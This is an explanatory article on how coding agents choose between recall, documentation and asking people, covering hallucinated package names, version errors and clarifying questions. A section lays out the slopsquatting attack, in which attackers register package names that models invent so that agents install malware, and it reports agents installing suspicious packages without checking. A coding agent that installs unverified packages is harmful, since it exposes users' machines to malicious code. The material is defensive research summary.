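# When coding agents should rely on recall, consult documentation, or ask a human

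## Three sources of knowledge and what each can supply

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and writes software over many steps, usually for a person who has described the task in ordinary language. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) defines coding agents by their ability to interact with a computing environment. Unlike a chatbot that suggests a change to a program, a coding agent makes the change and runs the result.

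Coding tasks often require knowledge that the request does not contain, such as the name of a function, the behavior of a library or the wishes of the person who asked. An agent can rely on recall, acting on what the model learned in training without looking anything up. It can also consult documentation or some other record, or ask the person it works for.

### The model, the harness and the training cutoff

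A language model by itself only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, turns that text into action by supplying tools, instructions and limits. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) defines the harness as everything in an agent except the model. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenHands are harnesses.

Inside a harness, the model works in a loop, which Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. Asked to fix failing tests, the model might run them, read the error messages, search for the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again. The result of each step goes into the context window, the limited working memory that holds the conversation, the files read so far and the output of commands.

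The harness also determines which sources an agent can use. An agent without a web tool cannot open an online manual. An agent that runs overnight in an automated process may have nobody to ask, and then it has to choose between recall and looking things up even when neither can supply the answer.

A model's training cutoff limits what it can recall. The cutoff is the date after which its fixed collection of training text contains little or nothing. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026 for all four of the company's current models. Other models in use have much earlier cutoffs. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of generated code, lists stated cutoffs going back to June 2024 and found none for DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot.

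A model's knowledge can become less reliable before its training-data cutoff. Anthropic's page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists both that cutoff and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which the model's knowledge is most complete and dependable. The two dates are the same for Fable 5.1, but *FinCutBench* (2026), a benchmark of what models know about finance, reports that the older Claude Haiku 4.5 has a reliable knowledge cutoff of February 2025 and a training-data cutoff of July 2025. One likely reason for the gap is that people keep writing about a month or a software release long afterward, so the training data contains less about the last months before the cutoff. Models also stay in use for a long time. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and promises not to retire it before September 2027, when its knowledge will be more than a year old.

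### How a model names a function that does not exist

A cutoff explains why a model lacks some facts. It does not explain why the model fills the gap with something false.

Programs use a library, a package of ready-made code, through its API, which is the set of functions, parameters and types the library offers. A model writes an API call the way it writes everything else, one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, favoring tokens that are likely given the text so far. Because programmers name things by convention, if many libraries call a setting `timeout` or `retries`, the model is likely to use those names even for a library that rarely appeared in its training data, whether or not that library uses them. This process doesn't check names against the library itself, so the model can write readable code that uses functions or parameters that don't exist.

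A hallucinated API is one that a coding agent uses but that doesn't exist. If the whole library is invented, it is a hallucinated package. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) counts nonexistent libraries, functions and parameters among these hallucinations. It separates them from syntax errors, which break the rules of the programming language but make no false claim about the world. A version error is similar to a hallucinated API, except that the API exists in some version of the library but is missing or different in the installed one.

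Language models tend to guess rather than admit that they are unsure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) puts much of the blame on training and grading that reward guesses. If a test awards one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right has a better expected score than "I don't know", so a model optimized for such tests learns to guess. Unlike a model taking such a test, a coding agent can look up information before it answers.

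### Adding retries to a payment client

Suppose the owner of a small subscription business gives an agent a one-line task: add retries to the payment client. The payment client is the part of the program that sends charges to Stripe, a payment company, through Stripe's Python library.

A coding agent can safely write a Python loop from memory because the syntax has barely changed in decades and appears in enormous amounts of training text. Looking it up would waste time.

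It is less obvious whether the library can already retry by itself, and how to turn that on. In Stripe's library, the parameter is `max_network_retries`, not `retries` as an agent might guess. It belongs to the `StripeClient` class, which was added in version 8, so a project on version 7 doesn't have that class. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* warns that even the default number of retries can "depend on the SDK, version, and how you construct the client" (the SDK, or software development kit, is here just the library). Getting this wrong does not always cause a crash. If the agent writes a loop of three attempts around a client that already makes three attempts, a single payment request can go out nine times.

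The agent can settle all of that by looking. The remaining difficulty is the word "retry", which has two meanings in the payments business.

When a connection fails, a program cannot tell whether its request went through, and carelessly sending it again might charge the customer twice. Stripe prevents this with an idempotency key, a unique label attached to the request. If the same label arrives again within 24 hours, Stripe does not start a second payment. Stripe's Python library adds these labels automatically.

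It can also mean charging a card again after the bank has declined it. Stripe's *Card declines* explains that card networks limit repeat attempts, recommends no more than eight, and lists a code, `do_not_try_again`, that rules out another attempt with the same card. But only the owner can decide whether to charge declined cards again at all or write to the customer first, and what should happen to the subscription if every attempt fails. For the subscription, Stripe's *Automate payment retries* describes four settings: cancel it, mark it unpaid, leave it past due or pause it.

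The one-line task therefore runs into three kinds of missing knowledge:

- Stable public facts, such as the syntax of a loop, are the same for everyone and change slowly. Recall is usually enough.
- Changing public facts, such as the name of a parameter in the installed version, are on record somewhere, but what the model learned may come from an older or a newer release. These are worth looking up.
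- Private intentions, such as the owner's policy on declined cards, are in somebody's head. Sometimes they are not even there yet, because the owner has never considered the matter until the agent raises it.

A task is underspecified when it leaves out information needed to build what the user wants. A clarifying question is a request to the user for that information.

The boundaries between these kinds can move. A fact about an obscure library may have been true for ten years but appear too rarely in the training text for an agent to recall it reliably. Once a person writes down an intention, an agent can look it up. Many projects keep a file of standing instructions for agents, named `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, and one line there about declined cards would save the owner an interruption. An agent can also assume some intentions because they are so widely shared, such as an honest business's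 wish not to charge a customer twice for one order.

### Looking things up by reading and running code

The usual way to give a model facts it may lack is to retrieve relevant text, such as documentation, and place it in the model's input. This helps only if the text describes the software the program uses. For example, Stripe's 24-hour rule for idempotency keys applies to version 1 of its API, while version 2 has a 30-day window and handles repeated requests differently. An agent working with one version gets the wrong answer if it retrieves the official documentation for the other.

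Inspecting the installed code avoids the problem of outdated information, because the agent reads the version the project uses. The library's files are normally on the same machine as the project, so the agent can check the version number, open the file that defines `StripeClient` and read the parameters. However, source code often gives no hint of why something works as it does or how its makers meant people to use it.

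The agent can also run the code. A call with the invented `retries` parameter stops with an error almost at once. Tests, which are small programs that check the behavior of a larger one, are a more systematic way to find such errors. In its Claude Code glossary, Anthropic calls it a "verification loop" when the model keeps working until such a check passes, instead of stopping once the result looks plausible.

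Tests cannot reveal a requirement that nobody wrote down. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) makes the general point that a machine can execute and inspect code, but human intent is not itself code. Suppose the agent writes a test that simulates a dropped connection and confirms that the client sends the request again. The test will pass whether the owner wants declined cards charged again for two weeks or never charged again. If the agent based the test on its own reading of what the owner asked for, a pass shows only that the program fits that reading.

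### Two opposite errors and how to measure them

To choose well between these sources, an agent needs some idea of how far to trust its own memory. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on uncertainty in language models, treats the model's uncertainty as the signal that should determine whether it uses internal knowledge, tools or human input.

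An agent can use a model's confidence to decide what to check only if that confidence is informative. Calibration is the agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model offers a hundred parameter names with 90% confidence each, about ninety of them exist. Calibration is not quite enough, though, because a model that assigns 70% to every name and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence doesn't help identify which names to check. A model can also be confident about what most owners want without knowing what a particular owner wants.

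Poor judgment leads to one of two opposite errors. The first is acting without checking. The agent writes `retries=2` from memory, or it schedules repeat charges on declined cards because that is how it understood the word. The invented parameter will probably cause a crash in the next test run. The repeat charges may show up on customers' bank statements, and they are hard to reverse. Claude Code can restore earlier versions of edited files, but Anthropic notes that it cannot undo actions that affect remote systems.

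The other error is checking or asking without need. For example, an agent might search the web for the syntax of a loop, or ask the owner which parameter a library takes, which the owner would probably have to look up too. Unneeded searches take time and money, and unneeded questions take a person's attention. Zhang and colleagues call the habit of using tools by default "tool overuse". Which error is worse depends on the expected harm from a mistake compared with the time, money and attention needed to prevent it.

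For questions to the user, two scores capture the two errors. Question precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a real gap in the task. It falls when the agent asks without need. Question recall is the share of the real gaps that the agent asks about, and it falls when the agent presses ahead without asking. (This is a different sense of "recall" from a model's memory of its training.)

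Say the payment task has four gaps: whether to charge declined cards again, how often, what to do with the subscription afterwards, and what to write to the customer. The agent asks five questions, and two of them each hit a different gap. Its question precision is 2/5, or 40%, and its question recall is 2/4, or 50%. To combine the two into one number, researchers often use F1, the harmonic mean:

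F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.40 × 0.50 / 0.90 ≈ 0.44

The harmonic mean is low if either score is low, so an agent can't do well by going to an extreme. The table adds two such agents, one that asks a single good question and one that asks about everything.

| Questions asked | Gaps found (of 4) | Question precision | Question recall | Ordinary average | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
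| 5 | 2 | 40% | 50% | 45% | 44% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 25% | 62.5% | 40% |
| 20 | 4 | 20% | 100% | 60% | 33% |

The ordinary average would rank both extreme agents above the moderate one, but F1 ranks them below it. F1 still weights every gap equally. Failing to ask about declined cards lowers question recall as much as failing to ask about the wording of an email, though only the first mistake risks charging people against the owner's wishes.

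## Invented package names: a 2024 study repeated on 2026 models

Anyone can check in a second whether a software package exists. Python programmers get most of their libraries from a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers from one called npm. Each package has a unique name in its registry, and `pip install` or `npm install` downloads whatever the registry holds under that name. Researchers can therefore ask a model for code, extract the package names and count how many do not exist. Two large studies did this with the same prompts, one on models from 2023 and 2024 and the other on models in use in 2026.

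### The 2024 baseline

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) collected 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code from 16 models. About half of their prompts were popular questions from Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest from the descriptions of popular packages. The researchers identified the packages the code relied on mostly by asking the model that had written it, then compared the names with lists of everything on PyPI and npm in January 2024. *We Have a Package for You!* won a distinguished paper award at the 2025 USENIX Security conference, where they presented it.

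In the 2024 study, 19.7% of the 2.23 million package names that models generated did not exist. The rate averaged 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the 13 open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%.

Many of the errors were repeatable. The researchers took 500 prompts that had led to an invented name and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name came back all ten times, and in 39% it never came back. Restricting a model to its most likely tokens did not reduce the errors, which suggests that an invented name is often the model's best guess rather than a result of random sampling. However, 81% of the distinct invented names came from only one of the 16 models.

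Outdated memory explains very few of the invented names. Only 133 of the 76,489 invented Python names (0.17%) had belonged to packages no longer on PyPI. Confusion between languages explains more, since nearly 9% of the invented Python names were real JavaScript packages.

### Five models from 2026

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. The fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, replaces all the numbers in earlier versions. It reports invented names as a share of all the packages a model mentioned, as the 2024 study did, and also reports the share of answers that contained at least one invented name.

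| Model | Invented, % of package mentions | Python only | JavaScript only | Answers with an invented name, % | Answers without usable code, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63 | 4.38 | 2.04 | 2.34 | 1.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09 | 5.13 | 1.67 | 2.75 | 18.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77 | 5.64 | 2.74 | 3.39 | 8.11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80 | 5.51 | 2.93 | 2.66 | 1.97 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02 | 5.95 | 2.67 | 2.15 | 31.51 |

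All five models have rates between that of the best model of 2024 and the commercial average of that year, so two years of progress did little to reduce this error. The big change is in open models, as DeepSeek V3.2 now has a rate in line with the commercial models. But it is far larger than the open models in the 2024 study, and Churilov warns that smaller ones still in use may invent names as often as before.

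GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented packages per mention but the lowest per answer, mainly because nearly a third of its answers were refusals or contained no usable code, and so could not contain an invented package. Churilov ran this model at minimal reasoning effort to save money, so the result may not hold at its normal settings.

In 2024, models invented 21.3% of JavaScript package names and 15.8% of Python ones. In 2026, every model tested invented a larger share in Python than in JavaScript. Churilov suggests this is because Python packages follow less regular naming conventions, but did not test that explanation. The two studies also extracted names differently. Churilov took them from install commands and import statements instead of asking the model for a list, so small differences between the two years are hard to interpret.

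The prompts are another weakness. They have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would make the measured rates too low. They also ask about software that was popular in 2023 or earlier, while Spracklen and colleagues found that models invented more names when the topic was recent. The models also answered from recall alone, with no way to search the web, query a registry or try to install the packages they named.

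### Checking names against the live registries

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper compared names with package lists from 2025, so a real package published after the list was compiled and before the experiment counted as invented. The new version queries the registries directly, using two independent methods for each. For PyPI these are two separate interfaces, and for npm they are the registry's own record and deps.dev, a separate package database.

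A name counts as absent only if both methods report it missing in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. If the methods disagree, the name counts as unknown. Churilov also compared each package's creation date with the date and time of the model's answer, because a package created afterwards did not exist when the model named it.

Together with stricter rules about what counts as a package name, this lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. The largest correction concerned import names. Many Python packages have one name for installing and another for importing. For example, programmers install the web-page parser Beautiful Soup as `beautifulsoup4` but import it as `bs4`. Earlier versions had counted such import names as inventions, although the code was correct.

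The correction lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's count of invented mentions from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 mentions removed, 189 were import names of real packages, 51 named packages that already existed, and 44 were strings that no registry would accept as a name. Most of the other 12 were unclear. The correction uses a published mapping that covers only about 1,157 common import names, so some correct Python code probably still counts as invented. That could account for part of the gap between Python and JavaScript.

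A coding agent could make the same mistake. If it searches PyPI for the name in an import statement, it may conclude that a real library does not exist.

### How an invented name becomes an attack

As long as nobody has published a package under an invented name, the install command fails and little harm follows. The danger starts when somebody does. Security researchers call this slopsquatting, by analogy with typosquatting, in which attackers register common misspellings of popular packages. In the threat model that Churilov adopts from Spracklen and colleagues, the attack has six steps:

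1. The attacker asks one or more models for code and notes which package names they invent.
2. The attacker publishes a malicious package under such a name. Anyone with an email address can do so, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews first-time uploads.
3. Later, a developer asks the same model, or a related one, for similar code.
4. The model uses the invented name.
5. The developer's package manager finds the name in the registry and installs the attacker's package.
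6. The malicious code runs on the developer's machine.

A coding agent may write the code and run the install command itself, in which case no person reads the name in between.

The attack depends on models inventing the same names repeatedly. Churilov found 104 names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm, that all five models invented, so one malicious package could reach customers of several AI companies. Just over half of these names differ by a single character from a registered package. Attackers can't register all of them. For example, four of the npm names are in a namespace that belongs to the Ember software project, where nobody else can publish.

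An accident made it possible to measure how often people register such names. On April 29, 2026, Churilov sent an earlier list of the shared names to PyPI's security team and the security company Socket. The next day, the list went into a public repository by mistake, and it stayed there until November. By then, somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 names that the models had invented, or about 1%. The share was about the same for names on the public list (1 of 104) and the others (24 of 2,178). The groups are small, so the comparison could have detected only a large effect of publication.

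Most of the 25 are probably not attacks, but Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 of them. Of the remaining three, one contained malware that npm removed and two were empty, one of which its publisher described as a reservation. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries took it down.

A harmless experiment showed how widely an invented package name can spread. Models often suggested installing the command-line tool of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, with `pip install huggingface-cli` instead of the correct `pip install -U "huggingface_hub[cli]"`. According to the security company Aikido, the researcher Bar Lanyado uploaded an empty package under the invented name, and it received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Alibaba had copied the wrong command into the instructions of one of its public repositories.

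In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, found an invented npm package called `react-codeshift`. According to TechTarget's *Slopsquatting explained*, the name had spread to 237 repositories through AI-written instructions for agents, and agents tried to install it every day until Eriksen registered it.

### Agents that can search

Giving an agent a search tool should prevent most of these errors, but there is little direct evidence on package names. The best-known test is in *Slopsquatting*, which Park wrote for Trend Micro, a vendor of security products. In 2025, Park ran ten programming tasks by hand using the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Claude Code and Codex invented roughly half as many package names as models without tools. Cursor, which Park had connected to a documentation service and live web search, did better still but made some errors.

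Park chose the ten tasks on which the models without tools had done worst, so some improvement was likely by chance alone. Several of the prompts also told the agent to use libraries that do not exist. An agent that repeats such a name has failed to check it but did not invent it. The agent can learn from the registry that the library is missing, but only the user can say which one they meant.

*Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested Cursor's command-line agent on a similar kind of name by asking it to download recent projects from GitHub, a site that hosts code. The request gave the project's name but not its owner, which the agent needed for the full address. The agent searched the web first in 939 runs and got the address right in 93.4% of them. It skipped the search in 442 runs, about a third of the total, and got the address right in 4. The researchers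 did not assign searching at random, and the model and the wording of the request influenced whether the agent searched, but the difference in accuracy is too large for that to explain much of it.

Search worked much less well in a study of skills, which are small bundles of instructions that agents can download from open registries. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Skills That Don't Exist*, asked models and agents to recommend skills for 15,000 requests. Most had web search and instructions to use it. Even so, 34.6% of the distinct names from Claude Code and 29.2% of those from Codex did not exist. (These shares count each name once, so they are not comparable with Churilov's.)

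The two results are easier to reconcile given what each search can find. A search for a GitHub project tends to find the project itself, with its owner's name in the address. Skill names are often plain descriptions of a task, so a search for one returns plenty of relevant pages whether or not any skill has that name. The agent then mistakes those pages for evidence that the skill exists.

Lists of real names work better, particularly if the model has to choose from them. Yuan and colleagues gave four open models the ten real skills closest to each request and allowed no others. The share of invented names fell from 40.8% to 3.2%, although even the best-defended system found the right skill only about one time in six. Spracklen and colleagues had added descriptions of real packages to the prompt, but only as hints. The rate of invented names fell from 16.1% to 12.2% for one model and from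 26.3% to 13.4% for another.

When asked to check package names they had generated, three of four models in the 2024 study could tell real packages from invented ones with more than 75% accuracy. On the same check for skill names, models did no better than chance. One likely reason is that packages had appeared in training data for years, while most of the models in the skills study had training cutoffs before the skills standard came out. If so, a model's doubts are least useful for new software, which it most needs to look up.

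### What a registry query can settle

For an agent about to add one package, querying the registry takes negligible time compared with writing and testing code. Churilov made 14,821 requests, at no more than one per second to each host, without a server error. If the registry has no such package, the agent can reject the name and look up the right one in the official installation instructions.

If the package does exist, it may not be the one the agent had in mind, or an attacker may have registered the name after seeing models invent it. Spracklen and colleagues reject simply comparing names with a list of existing packages as a defense, because the attacker's package is on the list once it is published.

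The creation date is more informative. A model cannot have learned a name from a package that was created after the model's training cutoff. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) uses similar clues and flagged two recently registered packages that listed no author. Both may be legitimate young projects, so the method recommends a review instead of blocking them. Popularity is a weaker clue, since even an empty `huggingface-cli` package got 30,000 downloads. A command in a well-known company's repository can also be wrong, as Alibaba's instructions were. The project that makes a package is the most reliable source for its name.

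Agents often skip such checks even when they could do them. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) reports that models which install a suspicious package without comment can recognize the problem when asked. It also reports that most of these failures are prevented by combining a short security instruction with an automatic check of names, sources and versions before installation.

Agents don't need to make this check often. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 changes that coding agents had proposed to public software projects. Only 1.3% added a new package to the project's list of dependencies, though this count leaves out names that an agent tried and then dropped. 29.5% added an import of a library, usually one that came with the language or the project already used. In those cases the name is seldom in doubt,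 but the agent can still write code for the wrong version.

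## Real libraries, wrong versions

Even when a library exists, an agent can write code for the wrong version of it, because developers rename parameters, move functions and remove old ones between releases.

Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues give an example in *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). They asked GPT-5.2 for a program that answers questions about a PDF file using LangChain, a framework for building applications on language models. The model chose suitable components, but three of its import statements did not match the current version of LangChain. One of them was for the component that reads PDF files:

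```python
# What GPT-5.2 wrote
from langchain.document_loaders import PyPDFLoader

# Where the component is now
from langchain_community.document_loaders import PyPDFLoader
```

`PyPDFLoader` exists, and the model used it for the right purpose. But LangChain's developers had moved it to another package, so the program could not run.

With fast-changing libraries, version errors can outnumber invented names. Majdoub and colleagues manually checked 100 programs that models including Mistral and DeepSeek wrote for frameworks such as LangChain. They found 93 wrong import paths, 17 deprecated imports (features that the library's developers have replaced and may remove), and 28 imports of things that do not exist. Not every wrong path is an old one, so the exact number of version errors is unclear.

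### Why models mix up versions

A model's training data contains code written for many versions of the same library. Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) point out in *LibEvoBench* that training compresses all of this code into a single set of weights, with no mechanism for keeping the versions apart.

Older usage has also had more time to accumulate in training data, because people keep writing about a release for years. A model may therefore produce the old form of a call even when its training data includes the new one. If the release came out after the training cutoff, the data won't include the new form at all.

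An agent that has learned only the newest version of a library can still fail by writing code that is too new for the project. Cipollone and colleagues collected about 70,000 dependency files from GitHub and found that projects often use versions well behind the latest release.

### PinTrace: which versions models choose

When an agent adds a library, it may also have to choose a version. Wang, Wu and colleagues (*Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, 2026) measured how well models do this from recall. Their benchmark, PinTrace, has 1,000 programming questions posted on Stack Overflow between 2020 and 2025 and covers 267 Python libraries. They tested ten models on it, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

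Each model answered under two prompts. One asked for a version number in a comment beside every import. The other asked for a `requirements.txt` file, which lists the libraries a Python project needs, with a version for each library. The researchers then checked whether each version existed, looked it up in a database of known vulnerabilities, installed it under Python 3.12 and ran a type checker, which looks for invalid calls without running the code. Stack Overflow questions don't come with tests, so the researchers also ran 724 tasks from BigCodeBench, an older benchmark that includes them.

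The table shows results for five of the ten models. The last four columns come from the comment prompt. "Supplied" means the prompt included a recent version of each library, without known vulnerabilities where possible.

| Model | Names a version in comments, % | Names a version in the file, % | Tasks with a vulnerable version, % | Same, versions supplied, % | Tasks passing tests, % | Same, versions supplied, % |
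|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2 | 6.5 | 46.2 | 10.9 | 48.6 | 46.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.4 | 15.5 | 50.5 | 15.0 | 7.3 | 45.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.3 | 8.5 | 50.7 | 15.8 | 18.2 | 52.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.3 | 51.3 | 54.0 | 25.0 | 15.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 94.2 | 40.5 | 50.4 | 15.8 | 9.8 | 46.8 |

The format made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed the tests on 48.8% of tasks with the file prompt and 7.3% with the comment prompt. Both prompts asked for versions, but the three commercial models usually left them out of the file. The installer then takes the latest release, which often worked better than a version the model remembered. Without versions, though, the same file can install different software next month.

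About 11% of the versions in comments did not match any release on PyPI, though most of these followed the library's numbering style. For example, several models named version 4.8.0 of the image library OpenCV, whose PyPI releases have four-part numbers such as 4.8.0.74.

The real versions tended to be old. The median version came out 9 to 31 months before the training cutoff, depending on the model. Both ends of that range are uncertain because they belong to Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, whose makers publish no cutoff, so the researchers asked the models for it. GPT-5.4's median version came out about 16 months before its published cutoff. An old version isn't necessarily wrong, but the models' choices varied little. For the popular web library `requests`, 75% of the versions they named were 2.31.0, although the library has more than 50 releases.

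### How to read the vulnerability figures

Across all ten models, 37% to 56% of tasks involved at least one library version with a known vulnerability. Wang and colleagues included only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability, so these figures are not estimates of the risk in ordinary Python code. Not every program that uses a vulnerable version is open to attack.

The researchers counted the latest release as of February 2026 whenever a model named no version, so the models did not choose some of the vulnerable versions. The vulnerable version counted most often was Django 6.0.1, with 400 mentions across all ten models. One of the ten, GPT-5.4, never named a version released after its August 2025 cutoff, and Django 6.0.1 is newer than that. At least some of the 400 mentions must therefore come from the counting rule.

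Vulnerable versions are much rarer in changes that agents propose to real projects. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined dependency changes in popular GitHub repositories. Of the versions that agents added or updated to, 2.46% had a vulnerability that was already public, compared with 1.64% for people. The agents and the people may have worked on different tasks, so this small difference is hard to interpret. The contrast with PinTrace is easier to explain, because the GitHub study did not select libraries for having vulnerabilities and counted individual dependencies, while a PinTrace task counts as vulnerable if any of its libraries is. Agents in real projects can also use package managers, which find current versions. Twist and Zhang found that agents recorded a version in 75% of the cases where they added a new dependency.

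### What went wrong with the versions, and what helped

In PinTrace's comment condition, for nine of the ten models, more than half of the 724 BigCodeBench programs stopped before any test could run, typically because the libraries would not install. Most of the failed tests in this condition had little to do with the code's logic.

Many of the old versions needed `distutils`, a module that Python 3.12 no longer includes. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Python 3.10, the share of DeepSeek V3.2's programs that installed and passed the type checker rose from 34% to 91%. The model often chose library versions that were compatible with each other, but only on an older Python.

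To confirm that the versions were at fault, Wang and colleagues took PinTrace programs that had failed to install and, without changing the code, tried up to three earlier and three later releases of the failing library. This fixed the installation in 17% to 55% of cases, depending on the model. They tried only a few releases, so the true share of failures caused by wrong versions may be higher.

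Telling the models to avoid versions with known vulnerabilities had almost no effect. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of tasks with a vulnerable version rose from 50.5% to 54.8%. Yet most of the vulnerabilities were public before the models' training cutoffs. A vulnerability may appear in a model's training data without the model being able to connect it to a version number when it writes code.

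Supplying the versions worked far better, as the table shows. Some vulnerable versions remained, partly because the models added libraries not on the supplied list. GPT-5.4 did no better on the tests, but the library versions it chose on its own had rarely stopped a program from running. An agent can get the same information from the registry and a vulnerability database instead of relying on recall.

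### Writing code for a version already installed

In most projects, somebody has already chosen the library versions, and the agent has to write code that works with them. Researchers have tested models on this since 2024, though the early scores come from models that are now obsolete.

VersiCode (2024) tests whether models can write code for a specified library version, comparing their code with the expected text without running it. Models often ignored the version. The same year, Chong Wang and colleagues (not the group behind PinTrace) had models complete code that used eight Python libraries. Of the relevant calls, 25% to 38% were deprecated, according to *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026). LibEvolutionEval, also from 2024, tests code completion in eight changing libraries. Models did better with documentation for the right version, according to *Beyond Repository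 Boundaries* (2026). Cipollone and colleagues object that most of LibEvolutionEval's tasks concern functions that never changed.

*Environment-Aware Code Generation* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares two other early benchmarks, both of which ran the generated code. CodeUpdateArena has 670 problems built on API changes that a language model made up, and tests whether researchers can update a model's knowledge of a function. The first GitChameleon has 116 problems based on real libraries.

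Its successor, *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025), is larger and asks for code that works with a stated version. It has 328 problems about documented changes in 26 libraries. The researchers chose versions that most of the models had probably seen in training, so the difficulty was telling the versions apart. One problem asks for a chart in version 0.13.0 of the plotting library Seaborn. GPT-4o-mini set the smoothing with `bw=1.5`, but that version uses `bw_method` and `bw_adjust` instead.

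The best models of early 2025 solved about half of the problems. When a solution failed, the researchers showed the model the error from one test and let it try again. GPT-4.1 rose from 48.5% to 63.4% on a separate set of hidden tests, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 48.8% to 65.9%. These gains may overstate the benefit in ordinary work, because each test targeted the change in its problem, and a project's own tests may never cover such a change.

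In LibEvoBench, Cipollone and colleagues tested how well newer models recalled PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy across 29 versions, without letting them use tools or run code. The models had to fill in a missing call, name a function from its description and list a function's parameters. GPT-5.4 averaged 92.0 out of 100 on functions that had stayed the same and 86.4 on those that had changed. GPT-5.5 scored 92.3 and 86.1, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3 and 82.4.

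In LibEvoBench, stating the target version in the prompt did not improve the choice of function. Supplying versions helped a lot in PinTrace because the mistake there was often the version number itself, which the prompt corrected. In LibEvoBench the number is correct from the start, and choosing the right function requires knowledge of the library at that version. Extra reasoning raised scores overall, but models still did worse on changed functions, especially in recent releases.

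These scores are not failure rates, because LibEvoBench accepts only the expected function name and counts a different function as an error even if it also does the job. A coding agent can also do things the models in this test could not, such as open the installed library or run the code and read the error message.

Majdoub and colleagues tested a system closer to an agent, which finds documentation, writes a program, tries to compile it and corrects the errors. On 300 tasks with fast-changing frameworks, it reduced library-related errors by 38% to 55% for five models, including GPT-5. About half of these errors remained, even with documentation and feedback.

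VersionExec, the benchmark in *Beyond Repository Boundaries*, runs programs under both old and new library versions. It leaves out tasks whose solution works under both, so it cannot measure an overall failure rate. None of these studies measures how often a current coding agent still delivers code with a version error when it has the library installed and tests to run, and the scores from 2024 and 2025 cannot be used to estimate that rate.

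### Which version errors are easy to see

How much a version error matters depends partly on whether anything goes visibly wrong.

| Version error | Example | How an agent can find it |
|---|---|---|
| The version does not exist | OpenCV 4.8.0 | Installation fails |
| The version does not fit the installed Python | An old package that needs `distutils` | Installation fails |
| A component has moved | `PyPDFLoader` in LangChain | The type checker or the first run reports an error |
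| A call is deprecated but still works | `CHKERRQ` in PETSc | Documentation or a deprecation warning |
| A default value has changed | The number of automatic retries | Release notes, or a test of that behavior |
| The version has a known vulnerability | `cryptography` 41.0.3 | A vulnerability database |

*An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* measured what static tools, mainly the type checkers Mypy and Pyright, catch in code from six models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Qwen3 8B. The tools detected 14% to 85% of library hallucinations, depending on the model and the benchmark. The study counts removed functions and parameters as hallucinations, because a tool cannot tell from the installed library alone whether they once existed.

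The upper figure is too high, because the type checkers often flagged the right program for the wrong reason. The researchers examined 600 failures by hand, and in the BigCodeBench sample the checkers had flagged 23% of the hallucinations, but only 10% for the right reason. The researchers estimate that even an ideal static tool could catch at most 48.5% to 77% of hallucinations, depending on the benchmark. Some errors depend on the data a program receives. NumPy's `random.choice`, for example, needs a one-dimensional list, but a checker that only tests for a list will accept one with the wrong shape. The models in this study are old, so the shares may differ for current models.

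Type checkers also raise false alarms. In PinTrace, 164 of GPT-5.4's 724 BigCodeBench programs failed the installation and type check, but 59 of those passed all their tests. Of the 560 that passed the check, 267 failed when run, mostly because they gave wrong results. An agent should therefore treat an error from the type checker as a reason to look at the library, and run the tests even if it reports none.

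Tests miss mistakes that do not affect the result they check. *An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc* (2026) describes one in PETSc, a library for scientific computing. Leading models often handle errors with `CHKERRQ`, which PETSc's developers deprecated in 2022. The code compiles and gives the correct answer, so it passes the tests, but it may break if a later release removes `CHKERRQ`.

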